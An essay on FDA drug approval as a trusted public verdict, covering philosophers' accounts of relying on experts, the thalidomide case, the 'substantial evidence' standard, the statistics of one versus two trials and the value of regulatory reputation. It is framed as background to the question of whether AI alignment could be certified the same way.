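# Drug approval as a trusted public verdict, and whether AI alignment could be certified the same way

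## What an approval verdict is and why people rely on it

In the United States, a company may not sell a new medicine until the federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. An approval verdict like this is an official yes or no on whether a firm may sell a product, which experts reach using evidence the public cannot assess. The FDA issues these verdicts routinely. Its *Novel Drug Approvals for 2026* listed 46 drugs by October 9, as many as its *Novel Drug Approvals for 2025* lists for that whole year, and both count only drugs new to the American market. Some researchers and legislators want a similar approval requirement for the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Whether the public could reasonably rely on a verdict about AI depends partly on why it is reasonable to rely on one about drugs.

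A doctor might prescribe giredestrant, a pill that blocks the estrogen receptor, to a woman with early breast cancer. The FDA approved it on November 23, 2026, for certain patients at intermediate to high risk of the cancer coming back. *FDA actions, week of November 23, 2026* (The Priority Review, 2026), a digest of agency notices, reports the main results. Researchers assigned 2,084 patients to giredestrant and 2,086 to standard hormone treatment. After three years, 92.4% of the giredestrant group were alive and free of invasive disease, compared with 89.6% of the standard treatment group. The hazard ratio was 0.70 (95% confidence interval 0.57 to 0.87), which means that the rate of recurrences and deaths at any given time was about 30% lower on giredestrant.

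To judge these numbers, she would have to know whether three years is long enough for this cancer, whether fewer recurrences will mean longer lives, and whether the investigators ran the trial properly. None of the figures covers side effects, so she can't use them to judge safety. In practice, her reason to think the pill is safe enough to take is that the FDA approved it and her doctor prescribed it.

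Philosophers call her situation epistemic dependence. In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) describes it as person B having good reasons to believe that person A has good reasons to believe a proposition p. B may never have done the inquiry behind p, may lack the competence to do it, and may not even understand A's evidence. Hardwig argues that B's belief is still rational, because otherwise most beliefs in any complex society would be irrational, and people would become less rational as their society learned more.

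Hardwig also holds, more controversially, that B's reason is no evidence for p. On this view, learning that competent FDA reviewers have studied the trial does not strengthen the patient's case for giredestrant. *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, a reply to Hardwig, rejects this "no-evidence thesis". The reply seems right about how people ordinarily use the word "evidence", since a competent reviewer's approval surely ought to raise the patient's confidence in the drug. This disagreement matters little here, because Hardwig grants in a footnote that most of the argument needs only the weaker point that B's reasons depend on A's. If the reviewers had no good grounds for approving the drug, the patient has no good grounds for relying on their approval.

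The chain of people vouching for one another can be long, and it has to end with somebody who has the evidence. Hardwig's example is a particle physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom did not know how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in it. Medicine is similar. *6 FDA Headlines You Missed in November 2026* (Brooks, 2026) describes decisions in fields ranging from neurology and kidney disease to psychiatry and dermatology. No doctor is expert in all of those, so doctors are laypeople too for most of what the agency approves.

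Hardwig allows a layperson to refuse to defer if she suspects that the expert has a stake in the answer, is lying, is covering for colleagues, or is giving in to pressure from others in the field. Such suspicions matter less between experts, who can test each other's arguments and catch a biased one. A patient can't test a reviewer's arguments, so she depends far more on the reviewer's honesty and independence.

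### How a layperson can judge an expert

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, argues that Hardwig overstates how blindly laypeople depend on experts. A layperson can gather evidence about an expert even without understanding the expert's subject. Goldman lists five sources of such evidence: the arguments that rival experts offer, agreement from other experts, credentials, interests and biases, and past track record. Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, uses similar evidence and is more optimistic about it. On her account, a citizen with a high-school education and access to the web can usually work out whom to believe, and so what to believe.

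Credentials are the easiest sign of expertise to find. Anderson ranks expertise in eight levels, from laypeople to the leaders of a field, and gives most weight to scientists who publish research in the field itself. A drug agency doesn't fit this ranking well, because it issues its decision as one body and patients seldom learn who reviewed their drugs. Goldman adds that credentials are ultimately a form of agreement, because established experts certify newcomers who have mastered what those experts consider fundamental.

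That makes it important to know what agreement is worth, and Goldman answers with probability theory. Let H be the claim that a drug is safe, and let X and Y stand for two experts each saying so. The first expert's word should shift a listener's odds on H by the ratio

P(X | H) / P(X | not H).

With both experts, the listener multiplies that ratio by a second one:

P(Y | X and H) / P(Y | X and not H).

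Suppose the first expert calls 90% of safe drugs safe, but also 30% of unsafe ones. The first ratio is then 3, and a listener who began at even odds becomes 75% confident that the drug is safe. If the second expert is just as good and reaches a view independently, the second ratio is also 3, and the listener's confidence rises to 90%. But if the second expert repeats whatever the first one says, they are equally likely to agree whether the drug is safe or unsafe. The second ratio is then 1, and the listener stays at 75%, however many more experts repeat the first one's view. A second expert who is only partly independent still adds evidence if they are more likely to agree when the first is right than when the first is wrong.

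An expert's interests are often easier to discover than whether the expert thinks independently. Goldman cites a 1999 study by Friedberg and colleagues of economic analyses of new cancer drugs. Analyses with nonprofit funding reached unfavorable conclusions 38% of the time, compared with 5% for those funded by drug companies. Companies may choose to fund analyses of their more promising drugs, so the gap doesn't prove that anybody lied. Still, just knowing who paid helps a reader judge how far to discount a favorable conclusion. Goldman warns that a bias shared by a whole field is harder to spot, because the outside experts who might confirm or correct a judgment have it too.

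Anderson develops one sign of a trustworthy expert further than the others: how the expert responds to criticism, which she discusses as epistemic responsibility. Experts who deserve belief answer objections from other competent people, share their data and submit to peer review. She imagines a denier of evolution who says that no transitional fossils exist. A paleontologist describes a series of them leading to modern whales, and the denier repeats the claim. A listener who knows nothing about fossils can see that the denier has not answered. This works less well when the denier offers a reply that looks like an answer, even if it is wrong, and Goldman cautions that quick and polished replies may only show good coaching.

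Goldman thinks a track record may be the best sign that someone is an expert. Laypeople can't judge some statements when an expert makes them, but can easily check them later. Hardly anyone can predict a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there that day can see whether it happens. Someone who gets many such predictions right must know something that others do not.

Medicines fit this pattern only in part. A patient can see a treatment work when it quickly cures an obvious illness, but a woman taking giredestrant can't. Nearly 90% of the women on the older treatment were also alive and free of invasive disease at three years, so if she stays well, she will never learn whether the new pill was the reason. She also can't tell whether the pill caused a rare side effect, because those show up as a difference in rates among thousands of people. She can know the agency's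 record over many drugs, but somebody else has to compile it for her.

Each of these signs bears on whether an expert deserves trust, which is different from whether people trust the expert. In *What makes a Good Auditor?*, a 2009 lecture, O'Neill complains that public debate confuses the two. She cites a 2007 British poll in which 90% of respondents said they trusted doctors to tell the truth and 18% said they trusted journalists to. Such polls measure attitudes, which can be badly wrong in both directions. For example, professional investors trusted the fraudster Bernard Madoff, and some parents distrusted a measles vaccine that was safer than the disease. Trustworthiness is much harder to measure, because untrustworthy people have to hide that they are untrustworthy. A patient needs warranted trust, meaning trust that depends on how reliable the trusted person or agency actually is, so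 an agency that became more popular without becoming more careful would not help her.

O'Neill thinks any system for holding experts to account should push them to behave well and give outsiders evidence they can use. She thinks many systems fail to provide that evidence. Her example is the medical consent form, which protects the doctor from liability but which the patient often cannot understand. People can at least understand a yes-or-no verdict, though it is of little use to them if approval is too easy to get.

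### What distinguishes approval from other public signals

A rating also condenses evidence into something simple, but the buyer still has to decide what score is good enough. Ratings can hide large assumptions. O'Neill points out that school league tables that count exam passes treat passes in all subjects as equivalent. Disclosure provides the evidence itself and leaves all the judging to the recipient. A conformity mark is more like approval, because it certifies that a product meets existing standards. Sometimes a firm must pass the assessment before putting the product into use, as the European Union's AI Act requires for systems it classes as high-risk.

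Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, use the term approval regulation specifically for rules under which a regulator requires a firm to test its product before taking a further step, such as releasing it, and then uses the results to decide whether the firm may take that step. Approval regulation combines required testing with the power to refuse, whereas many other rules only require tests or only restrict who may enter a market. Each of these features strengthens the other. Because the regulator can say no, firms test more than they otherwise would and follow the methods the regulator prefers. A drug company also expects to return with its next product, so it has a reason to stay on good terms with the regulator even when its current products are selling well.

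In the United States, a company generally tests a molecule on animals first, then needs Investigational New Drug status before testing it on people. Phase I trials look for basic toxicity, usually in healthy volunteers. Phase II and Phase III trials examine safety and effectiveness in patients with the disease. The company then submits a new drug application, an enormous file of trial results and manufacturing data. FDA staff review it along with the proposed label, which sets out the drug's uses and risks. If the FDA approves the drug, it begins post-market surveillance, in which it collects reports of harm, inspects factories and may require further trials, often called Phase IV. It can later change the label or take the drug off the market.

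The legal duty to prove that a drug works dates from 1962. Much of the FDA's power comes from its reputation, according to the political scientist Daniel Carpenter, whose history of the agency Kathleen Boozang reviewed for the online law journal Jotwell in 2012.

The public would most want a verdict on an AI system's alignment, meaning how reliably it pursues the aims its developers and users intend, including when nobody is observing it. Alignment is different from capability, since a very capable system may pursue the wrong aims. It also requires more than good behavior during a test.

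### Five conditions for relying on a verdict

Together, these arguments suggest a working list of conditions under which it is reasonable to rely on an approval verdict, though no author proposes the list in this form.

1. The verdict has a definite object and a definite standard of proof. Carpenter and Ezell stress that drug law regulates an identifiable thing, the molecule. Without that, and without a known standard, "approved" would leave the patient guessing at what anyone had established.
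2. The judge is competent and has a track record that outsiders can examine. This is Goldman's best sign, moved from the individual expert to the institution.
3. The judge is independent of the people who gain or lose by the answer. Hardwig, Goldman and Anderson all treat a stake in the outcome as a reason to discount what an expert says.
4. The judge gives reasons openly enough for competent critics to attack them, and answers the attacks. The patient needn't follow the dispute in detail, but somebody able to find a mistake must have the chance to look for one.
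5. The judge goes on looking for mistakes after the verdict and corrects them. Hardwig concedes that even the best experts of the day may be wrong, and a yes that nobody could withdraw would make every such error permanent.

A layperson, however, may be unable to tell whether the conditions hold. Hardwig admits that a layperson who asks good questions will catch only the more obvious quacks. O'Neill's point about concealment adds to the difficulty, because a judge who has lost independence has every reason to keep appearing independent. Anderson's answer is that a few web searches are usually enough. This is much more convincing for her own case of climate change, where there are decades of research and formal statements of consensus to find, than for a drug in its first week on sale.

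A patient doesn't have to check the agency herself, because rival scientists, journalists and courts can do it on her behalf. Some failures are also visible to anyone, such as a serious criticism that gets no answer or a dangerous drug that stays on the market after the harm is known. This helps, but she still relies on others. Hardwig says that consulting one expert about another only extends and refines the reliance, and the same applies here. She now needs some reason to think that these other people are looking, and that she would hear about it if they found something.

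## Thalidomide and the legal standard of proof for drugs

Before 1938, a company needed no federal approval to sell a new drug in the United States. A 1906 law let the government prosecute the seller or seize the product, but only after an adulterated or mislabeled drug was on sale. In 1937 more than 100 people died from elixir of sulfanilamide, a poisonous medicine that nobody had properly tested. Congress responded the next year by giving the FDA authority to check that drugs were safe before companies sold them, as a former FDA employee recounts in Asterisk.

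Under the 1938 law, a company's new drug application took effect automatically, normally after 60 days, unless the FDA blocked it. To do that, the FDA had to give the company notice and the chance of a hearing, and then find that the evidence didn't show the drug to be safe. One FDA reviewer recalled at least one drug going to market simply because the time ran out, according to Smithsonian Magazine. Between 1938 and 1962, 9,457 applications took effect. Companies also sold thousands of close copies of those drugs without applying. So a patient in 1960 could not infer from a drug being on sale that the government had reached any conclusion about it.

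### The thalidomide application

Chemie Grünenthal began selling thalidomide in West Germany as a sleeping pill in 1957. It seemed so harmless that people could buy it without a prescription, and many pregnant women took it for morning sickness. The William S. Merrell Company applied for American approval on September 12, 1960 (Warsh 2018), enclosing glowing reports of the drug's use in Europe. The FDA treated the application as routine and gave it to its newest medical officer, Frances Kelsey, a physician and pharmacologist. Kelsey recalled that her supervisors expected an easy case: "There will be no problems with sleeping pills" (WTOP, *She stood between a dangerous drug and a generation of American babies*, 2024).

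Kelsey thought there were too few clinical reports, and most were doctors' testimonials backed by little scientific study. She had seen similar evidence in earlier work for a medical journal, where, according to Discover's *The Heroine of the FDA*, she had learned the names of doctors who kept appearing on weak articles. She asked Merrell for better data. Whenever she judged the application incomplete, the company had to resubmit it, and the 60 days began again.

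In December 1960 a British medical journal published reports of peripheral neuritis, a painful inflammation of the nerves, in people taking thalidomide. Kelsey noted that three or four months of use could cause severe nerve damage. She asked Merrell about this, and then for evidence that the drug was safe in pregnancy. Her earlier research on malaria drugs had taught her that a mother and her unborn baby may react differently to the same substance. Nobody at the FDA had heard of any birth defects yet. Kelsey objected that a drug that could injure an adult's nerves might also injure a fetus, and that Merrell had not shown otherwise.

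About a year after the application arrived, researchers in Germany and Australia linked thalidomide to clusters of babies whose hands and feet grew directly from their shoulders and hips. By then the drug was on sale in more than 20 countries. WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026) reports more than 2,500 injured babies in Germany alone. Scientific American's *Was Thalidomide Safe?* describes an early sign of the danger. Before the drug's launch, a Grünenthal employee took samples home to his pregnant wife, and their daughter was born without ears on Christmas Day, 1956.

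The United States had 17 known cases of birth defects from thalidomide. The drug was never sold in American pharmacies, but the rules of the time let companies give doctors unapproved drugs as experimental samples. Merrell did so, and some of those doctors gave thalidomide to pregnant women.

Kelsey deserves the credit she got, but the system left much to chance. Thalidomide was only her second application, so she had no backlog. A busier or more trusting reviewer could have let the 60 days pass without a decision, and the drug would have gone on sale.

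### What Congress changed in 1962

Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings on drug reform, but his bill was failing. His subcommittee then leaked a story about Kelsey to a newspaper, and the article revived the bill in July 1962. Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris amendments that October.

The amendments ended the automatic approval of new drugs when the FDA did not object. The FDA now had 180 days to approve or disapprove an application, and a company could not sell a new drug until the agency approved it. The amendments also required researchers to obtain consent from the people on whom they tested experimental drugs, unless the researcher judged this infeasible or against the person's interests. Most importantly, companies now had to prove that their drugs worked. The FDA had to refuse any drug that lacked "substantial evidence" of effectiveness, and to withdraw earlier approvals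 of drugs that lacked it.

This last change had little to do with thalidomide, which was unsafe but, as far as anyone knew, did help people sleep. Kelsey held it back under the FDA's safety authority, which dated from 1938. If the law had required proof of effectiveness in 1960, Merrell could probably have supplied it with a few weeks of trials in adults with insomnia, which would have revealed nothing about birth defects. The 1962 law did respond to the thalidomide case by ending automatic approval and tightening the rules on experimental drugs.

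The effectiveness requirement came from an older worry that doctors could not judge well whether the drugs they prescribed worked. Kefauver's antitrust subcommittee had been airing this worry in its hearings. Carpenter argues that this pattern is typical, and that the FDA and its allies in Congress had wanted these powers for some time and used the thalidomide disaster to get them.

There is still a good reason to judge safety and effectiveness together. The FDA's 2026 draft guidance for companies, *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products*, explains that all drugs have adverse effects, so calling one "safe" means judging that its benefits outweigh its risks. A useless drug has no benefits to outweigh them. By this definition, the FDA could not really have judged safety before 1962 without forming some view of effectiveness. The amendments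 required it to base that view on proper evidence.

### How "substantial evidence" acquired a meaning

The 1962 law defines substantial evidence as evidence from "adequate and well-controlled investigations" by qualified experts. Such experts must be able to conclude "fairly and responsibly" from those investigations that the drug, used as its label describes, will have the effect the label claims. The standard applies to each claimed effect, so the same drug can meet it for one disease and fail it for another.

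The phrase "substantial evidence" sounds weaker than the requirement is. Congress used it in place of "preponderance of the evidence", the usual standard in civil cases, which requires a claim to be more likely true than false. Lawyers normally regard substantial evidence as the lower standard. The requirement is strict because its definition limits what counts as evidence, so doctors' letters praising a drug could not satisfy it alone, however many there were.

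The FDA first applied the standard on a large scale to drugs already on the market. The 1962 law treated every application then in effect as approved, but gave manufacturers two years to gather proof of effectiveness. To judge that proof, the agency hired the National Academy of Sciences–National Research Council, which set up panels of outside experts. The panels examined about 16,500 claims for roughly 4,000 drugs. They found that 70% of the claims lacked substantial evidence, and that 434 drugs, about one in nine, were effective for everything their makers claimed.

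These numbers show how little a patient before 1962 could conclude about a drug's effectiveness from the FDA's decision to allow it on the market. They don't mean that most older medicines were useless, since a panel could reject a claim for lack of a decent study.

In 1970 the FDA wrote down what "adequate and well-controlled" meant. A study needed a clear objective, suitable subjects, comparable groups, and steps to reduce bias in both the patients and the people observing them. It also needed a control, for which the rules recognized four options:

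- no treatment, where the outcome is objective and the placebo effect negligible
- a placebo, meaning an inactive imitation of the drug
- an established treatment
- the known course of the disease in earlier patients, for example where it is usually fatal

Studies without proper controls could support a claim but never carry it alone. The FDA would not consider isolated case reports at all.

The drug company Hynson, Westcott & Dunning took its objections to the Supreme Court. It made Lutrexin, a drug for premature labor, threatened miscarriage and painful periods. The FDA had told the company that its studies were too poorly controlled to support its claims, but the old law allowed the agency to consider only safety, so it let the application take effect in 1953. When the review of older drugs began, Hynson submitted a list of published articles, an unpublished study and a sample testimonial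 letter, which did not persuade the expert panel. The FDA asked for more data, found those inadequate too, and withdrew its approval without the hearing Hynson wanted.

In *Weinberger v. Hynson, Westcott & Dunning* (1973), the Supreme Court upheld nearly all of the FDA's changes to the standard. Justice William Douglas wrote that Congress had worried that "impressions or beliefs of physicians, no matter how fervently held, are treacherous". The FDA could deny a hearing to a company with no evidence that met the 1970 rules, because it could not have finished the review if it had to hold a hearing for every doubtful drug. A company also could not avoid the standard by arguing that doctors generally recognized its drug as effective, since that recognition had to rest on substantial evidence too.

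Hynson did win its hearing, because a majority of the justices thought the company had submitted enough evidence to deserve one. The Court also noted that some of the rules were too vague for the agency to apply without a hearing. Anyone can see whether a study includes a statistical analysis, but deciding whether its subjects were "suitable" takes judgment. So even after 1973 the standard left experts plenty to argue about, though it did settle that they should be arguing about the quality of controlled studies.

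### Why two trials

The law uses the plural "investigations", which the FDA took to mean that a company should normally run at least two successful trials.

Suppose companies test 1,000 candidate drugs, of which 100 are effective. Each trial has a 90% chance of passing an effective drug, known as its power. A useless drug passes by luck 2.5% of the time, which corresponds to the usual threshold for statistical significance.

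| | Effective drugs | Useless drugs | Share that are effective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any trial | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| Passed one trial | 90 | 22.5 | 80% |
| Passed two independent trials | 81 | 0.6 | 99% |

An effective drug passes a trial 90% of the time and a useless one 2.5% of the time, so each independent pass multiplies the odds that the drug works by 36. Those odds start at 1 to 9, rise to 4 to 1 after one pass, and reach 144 to 1 after two. Goldman applies the same arithmetic to experts who agree with each other.

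The second trial removes about 22 useless drugs, but it also rejects 9 effective ones that had passed the first, on top of the 10 that the first rejected. It also takes time and money. Whether it is worthwhile depends on how bad it is to sell a useless drug compared with withholding an effective one, which will differ between a fatal disease with no treatment and a mild one with several.

The result is also quite sensitive to the assumptions, probably most of all to the starting share of effective drugs. If half the candidates work, 97% of those that pass a single trial are effective, so a second trial adds little. If only 2% work, just 42% of those that pass one trial are effective. Nobody knows the true share for a given group of drugs, and it surely varies a lot between diseases.

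Power can also be lower than planned, for instance when a trial is too small. Even at 50% power, about 98% of the drugs that pass both trials are effective, but 75 of the 100 effective drugs fail at least one trial.

The two trials also need to be independent, because a second trial protects against bad luck but not against a mistake that both share. Suppose a flaw in the standard trial design makes 5% of the 900 useless drugs look effective every time. Those 45 drugs will pass however often a company repeats the trial, and the share of drugs passing both trials that are effective drops from 99% to 64%. For this reason, the FDA now advises that two trials with different designs may be more persuasive than two identical ones.

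The calculation also assumes that a company runs exactly two trials and reports both. If it could run five and submit the best two, a useless drug would get through about 59 times in 10,000 instead of 6. The agency therefore expects to see all the relevant trials, and a well-run trial that shows no effect can weaken the evidence from the successful ones.

Finally, the calculation treats every drug as either effective or useless, but many drugs have a small effect. A very large trial can detect a benefit too small for any patient to notice. The FDA has to judge separately whether the effect matters and whether it justifies the drug's risks.

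### One trial as the default

In 1997 Congress amended the definition of substantial evidence to let the FDA accept one adequate and well-controlled investigation "and confirmatory evidence" if it determines that they are enough to establish effectiveness. Two trials officially remained the normal expectation, but practice moved away from it, especially for cancer drugs. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) reviewed the new drugs approved from 2016 through 2024 and found that, from 2017 on, the most common number of supporting studies per approval was one.

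Prasad and Makary (2026) made this official policy in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*. Martin Makary was then the FDA's commissioner, and Vinay Prasad ran its center for vaccines and other biological products. They announced in February that the agency would now expect one pivotal trial, a main trial designed to support approval, along with confirmatory evidence. That evidence could include laboratory work on how the drug acts, results in a related disease, or data on similar drugs. The FDA could still ask for a second trial, for example if a drug's mechanism was unclear. The agency issued its draft guidance in June, and the law firm Arnold & Porter suggests in *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026) that the FDA may now have to justify requiring a second trial.

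Prasad and Makary accept the statistical case for two trials, and give the same figures as the calculation above: a useless drug passes one trial 250 times in 10,000, and two trials about 6 times. But they argue that a second trial matters most when companies test substances more or less blindly. Researchers now often know what a drug does in the body before the main trial begins, so more of the candidates should work. In the calculation above, this would mean a starting share well above 10%. They add that a pivotal trial costs $30 million to $150 million and can take years, and that a second trial doesn't help if both use a poor comparison treatment or a dubious measure of success. They also think FDA staff could examine a single trial more carefully.

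Their best example is imatinib, a leukemia drug that the FDA approved in 2001 based on blood counts, a stand-in for the outcomes patients care about. The drug's effect was so large that it later showed up in national death rates. It is a fair illustration of what good biology can do, though they picked it knowing how well it had turned out.

A single large trial can also protect against chance results as well as two smaller ones, if it has to meet a stricter threshold. A useless drug passes two trials about 6 times in 10,000, so one trial with a threshold that strict would let through no more useless drugs. Some trials meet that threshold. For example, the confidence interval for giredestrant, the breast cancer pill, implies that a drug no better than standard treatment would produce a result that good only about 5 times in 10,000. In *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials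 for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026), Robert Califf, a former FDA commissioner, makes a similar point about the large heart disease trials he worked on.

The draft guidance lets the threshold vary between trials. The FDA warns that the usual 2.5% may not be strict enough when there was little prior reason to expect a drug to work. It may accept a looser threshold in some other cases, such as serious diseases without a good treatment. This makes sense statistically, but the standard then depends heavily on somebody's estimate of the drug's chances of working, as judged before the trial began, and companies have an interest in that estimate being high.

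Confirmatory evidence could replace a second trial in the calculation only if it were about 36 times as likely to turn up for an effective drug as for a useless one. Good trials of a closely related drug might come near that. But the draft also says that when the single trial is highly persuasive, the early research that justified running it may be enough confirmation. That research is already part of the reason for giving the drug a 10% or 50% chance of working, so using it again after the trial would count it twice. The main safeguard is then the requirement that the trial be highly persuasive, so a lot depends on how strictly the FDA enforces it.

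A second trial also exposes more patients to the drug, which makes rare side effects more likely to appear. If a side effect strikes one patient in 1,000, the chance that it appears at least once is 63% among 1,000 treated patients and about 86% among 2,000. According to the draft, a trial big enough to prove effectiveness may be too small to establish safety, and the FDA may then need a larger, longer or additional trial.

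Several former officials objected to how the agency made the change. Richard Pazdur, who long led its work on cancer drugs, said he left partly because of the policy and the way it became public. Peter Pitts, a former associate commissioner, told Al-Faruque that a two-page opinion article was no substitute for explaining who had been consulted and what data the decision was based on. Califf found the approach reasonable and noted that more than half of approvals already relied on one trial, but he wanted more detail than would fit in an article.

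European regulators have accepted single trials since 2001 if the results are "exceptionally compelling", according to Clinical Supply Leader's *The "Super-Pivotal" Trial And Clinical Supply*. In September 2026, leaders of the European Medicines Agency argued against making one trial a rigid default. Public comments on the American draft closed that same month, and it was still a draft in early December. Makary had resigned in May, and *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner* (Bascom and Cooper, 2026) reports that his acting successor has since resigned too, so someone else will decide the final wording.

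## How the FDA's reputation turned approval into a public signal

Most patients could not say whether one trial or two supported the approval of their drug, or what counts as substantial evidence. A stricter standard of proof can change what they believe about a drug only if they already trust the agency that applies it. *Reputation and Power* (2010), Carpenter's history of the FDA, is largely about how Americans came to trust the agency and what it gained from that trust.

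Carpenter and Krause (2012), in *Reputation and Public Administration*, define an organization's reputation as a set of beliefs about its capacities, intentions, history and mission, which several audiences hold at once. The FDA's audiences include Congress, drug companies, scientists and the general public. Henry Miller, a former FDA official, reviewed the book in Issues in Science and Technology's *Drug Kingpin* and quotes Carpenter's division of reputation into four parts:

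- performative: does the agency get its decisions right?
- technical: does it have the knowledge and methods to get them right?
- procedural: does it follow the procedures that law and science suggest?
- moral: does it show compassion to the people its decisions affect, and does anyone influence it improperly?

In Carpenter's account, a good reputation supports three kinds of power. The FDA can order companies to act, for example to recall a product, it can keep a drug off the market, and it can define the terms in which everyone else thinks about drugs. Carpenter calls the third kind conceptual power, and no statute explicitly grants it. Asterisk gives the phases of clinical trials and the working meaning of "efficacy" as examples. After 1962 the courts tended to defer to the agency, and other countries copied its methods.

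FDA officials worked to build this reputation. *The Conquering Bureaucracy*, a review of Carpenter's book in Reason by the political scientist Keith Whittington, describes how they flew around the country with reporters to seize bottles during the 1937 elixir poisonings. Newspapers at first played the story down as one about Black patients in the South. That changed when the secretary of agriculture, whose department then included the FDA, handed out photographs of a six-year-old white girl who had died.

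### The story that made Kelsey famous

In the summer of 1962, Senator Kefauver's opponents gutted his drug bill at a meeting he didn't know about. A few weeks later, one of his aides tipped off the *Washington Post* about Frances Kelsey and thalidomide. One reporter turned the story down. An editor who wanted an interviewer "with a capacity for outrage" then gave it to Morton Mintz, who had never written about medicines, as Mintz recalls in Nieman Reports' *Voyages of Discovery Into New Media*. The article ran on July 15. In August, while the bill was still before Congress, President Kennedy gave Kelsey a medal at a well-publicized ceremony. Carpenter calls the affair "a carefully timed leak designed to influence the passage of impending legislation".

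The story was true, even if it was leaked for political reasons. Mintz was also fairly careful about what he credited Kelsey with. The opening, which he reprinted in *Morton Mintz, NF ’64*, attributes the outcome to her "skepticism and stubbornness", not to inspired prophecy. She had regarded the drug's safety as unproved. The headline, "'Heroine' of FDA Keeps Bad Drug Off Market", was accurate, but patients still received the drug as experimental samples. Merrell gave doctors more than 2.5 million of these tablets. About 20,000 patients took them, and doctors reported that 624 of those patients were pregnant, according to Seidman's *The Politics of Policy Analysis* (1977).

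The FDA's refusal to approve thalidomide sent such a strong signal because other countries had sold the drug, so Americans could see what they had been spared. Normally, when the agency refuses a drug, nobody takes it, so the evidence that would justify the refusal never appears. Carpenter told Harvard Gazette's *Peering into gearworks of FDA* that Kelsey's refusal was "the most vivid event" in building the agency's reputation. If Merrell had applied to the FDA before anyone sold thalidomide abroad, the same refusal would have looked like a needless delay of a harmless sleeping pill.

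It was still one decision by one reviewer. In 1960, the year Merrell applied, the FDA approved Enovid, the first birth control pill. Only 132 women had taken it continuously for a year or more, though women might go on to take it for decades. Mintz, who later wrote a critical book about the Pill, stresses that the issue was whether the evidence justified releasing it, not whether it was unsafe. Someone who knew only about Enovid would have had a very different idea of how carefully the agency worked.

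### Why a market needs a verdict people believe

In 1970 the economist George Akerlof used the market for second-hand cars to show how buyers who can't tell good products from bad ("lemons") may end up with no good ones to buy. The same reasoning applies to medicines. Suppose half the drugs for sale work and are worth $100 to a patient, and the other half are worthless. A working drug costs $60 to supply, mostly because of the research behind it, and a useless one costs $10. A patient who can't tell them apart will pay at most $50 for either. At that price the makers of working drugs lose money and leave the market. Once patients realize that only useless drugs remain, they stop buying, even though many would have paid $80 for a drug that worked.

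Now suppose an agency approves 90% of the working drugs and 10% of the useless ones. Nine in ten approved drugs work, so a patient who knows this will pay up to $90, and making good drugs is profitable again. But if she thinks the agency approves drugs more or less at random, she will still offer $50 and the market will fail as before, however good the reviewers are. In this example, the market survives only if patients believe that at least 60% of approved drugs work.

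A regulator's reputation has an economic value separate from its accuracy, which can help drug sales but harm patients. For example, a drug might be worth $100 to a patient if it works and nothing if it doesn't. If patients believed that 90% of approved drugs worked when only 50% did, the drugs would sell well, but patients would pay up to $90 for something worth $50 on average.

Buyers probably find it even harder to judge the quality of a medicine than that of a used car. Seidman points out that the doctor chooses the drug but neither pays for it nor takes it, and can't learn much about it from treating a few patients. Most of the doctor's information comes from the manufacturer. Manufacturers care about their reputations, but apparently not enough to be candid without regulation. When they sold the same drugs in Latin America, where regulation was lighter, they generally made larger claims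 and gave fewer warnings than in the United States.

A private organization can also act as the gatekeeper. From 1905 the American Medical Association ran a council that gave a seal of approval to drugs it considered safe and effective, and its journal refused advertisements for those it considered unsafe. Federal regulators often relied on the council's analysis. But companies could sell drugs without the seal, and the association eventually dropped the program after the FDA gained the power to refuse approval.

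That power also affects how much people know about a product. *Approval Regulation and the Endogenous Provision of Confidence* (Carpenter, Grimmer and Lomazoff, 2009) models a firm that knows how its product did in earlier tries that the regulator can't see. The firm can pay for up to two more tests, whose results are public, and then either submits the product or gives up. The regulator wants somewhat higher quality than the firm does.

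Suppose a product succeeded in four of ten earlier tests and the regulator requires an expected success rate of 41%. The firm would otherwise sell it without more tests, since tests cost money, but now it has to run them. One more success would bring the record to five out of eleven, or 45%, which meets the requirement. A product with three successes in ten would need two more in a row, making five out of twelve, or just under 42%. In both cases, people learn more about the product from the extra tests. Carpenter and his coauthors show that consumers will then use such products more, and switch to better ones more readily, even if average quality has hardly improved. The model assumes honest, unbiased tests and leaves out some of the costs of regulation, and they say that it does not by itself justify creating an FDA for other products.

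Coronary stents, the small tubes that hold open narrowed heart arteries, provide some evidence for this effect. *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality* (Grennan and Town, 2020) compared the United States, where the FDA required proof that stents were effective, with the European Union, where private bodies certified only their safety. European doctors could choose among 39 stents on average, compared with 11 for American doctors. But researchers had published a clinical trial for 85% of the stents the FDA had approved and 20% of those sold only in Europe.

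Some stents already on sale in Europe were also going through American trials. As those trials went on, European hospitals used these stents more, and their use became less erratic. Stents outside the trials showed neither change. Grennan and Town estimate that the European market would shrink significantly if nobody had to test stents. This supports the claim that required testing gives buyers confidence, but these buyers were cardiologists who followed the research closely, so it is weaker evidence about patients who know only that a product is approved.

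### Firms that expect to return

In 1987, the biotechnology company Genentech lost a quarter of its stock market value overnight after word got out that an FDA advisory panel had doubts about its first big drug. Its president, Kirk Raab, said of the FDA, "They own you body and soul." Genentech expected to bring the agency many more drugs, and Raab concluded that a drug company had better be the FDA's friend.

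Suppose a company could earn an extra $200 million by hiding a bad result, with a 30% chance that the FDA finds out. If reviewers would then distrust everything else the company submitted, costing it $1 billion on later drugs, the expected loss is $300 million and the company does better by reporting the result. A company with one drug and no plans for another has no later sales to lose, so only legal penalties can deter it. If the chance of discovery is 10%, the expected loss drops to $100 million, and even a company with many drugs planned does better by hiding the result.

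Large companies have hidden results. Eli Lilly knew of deaths among patients taking its arthritis medicine, and Hoechst knew of deaths among patients taking its antidepressant. Both failed to report many of them. A congressional subcommittee found out, and prosecutors brought criminal charges. Both companies had every reason to expect further dealings with the FDA, so that expectation is not enough to deter companies from hiding results unless they are also likely to be caught.

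The FDA is in a similar position with the public. Approving one dangerous drug can make people doubt all its other approvals, so its officials have a strong motive to avoid that mistake.

### Mistakes that nobody sees

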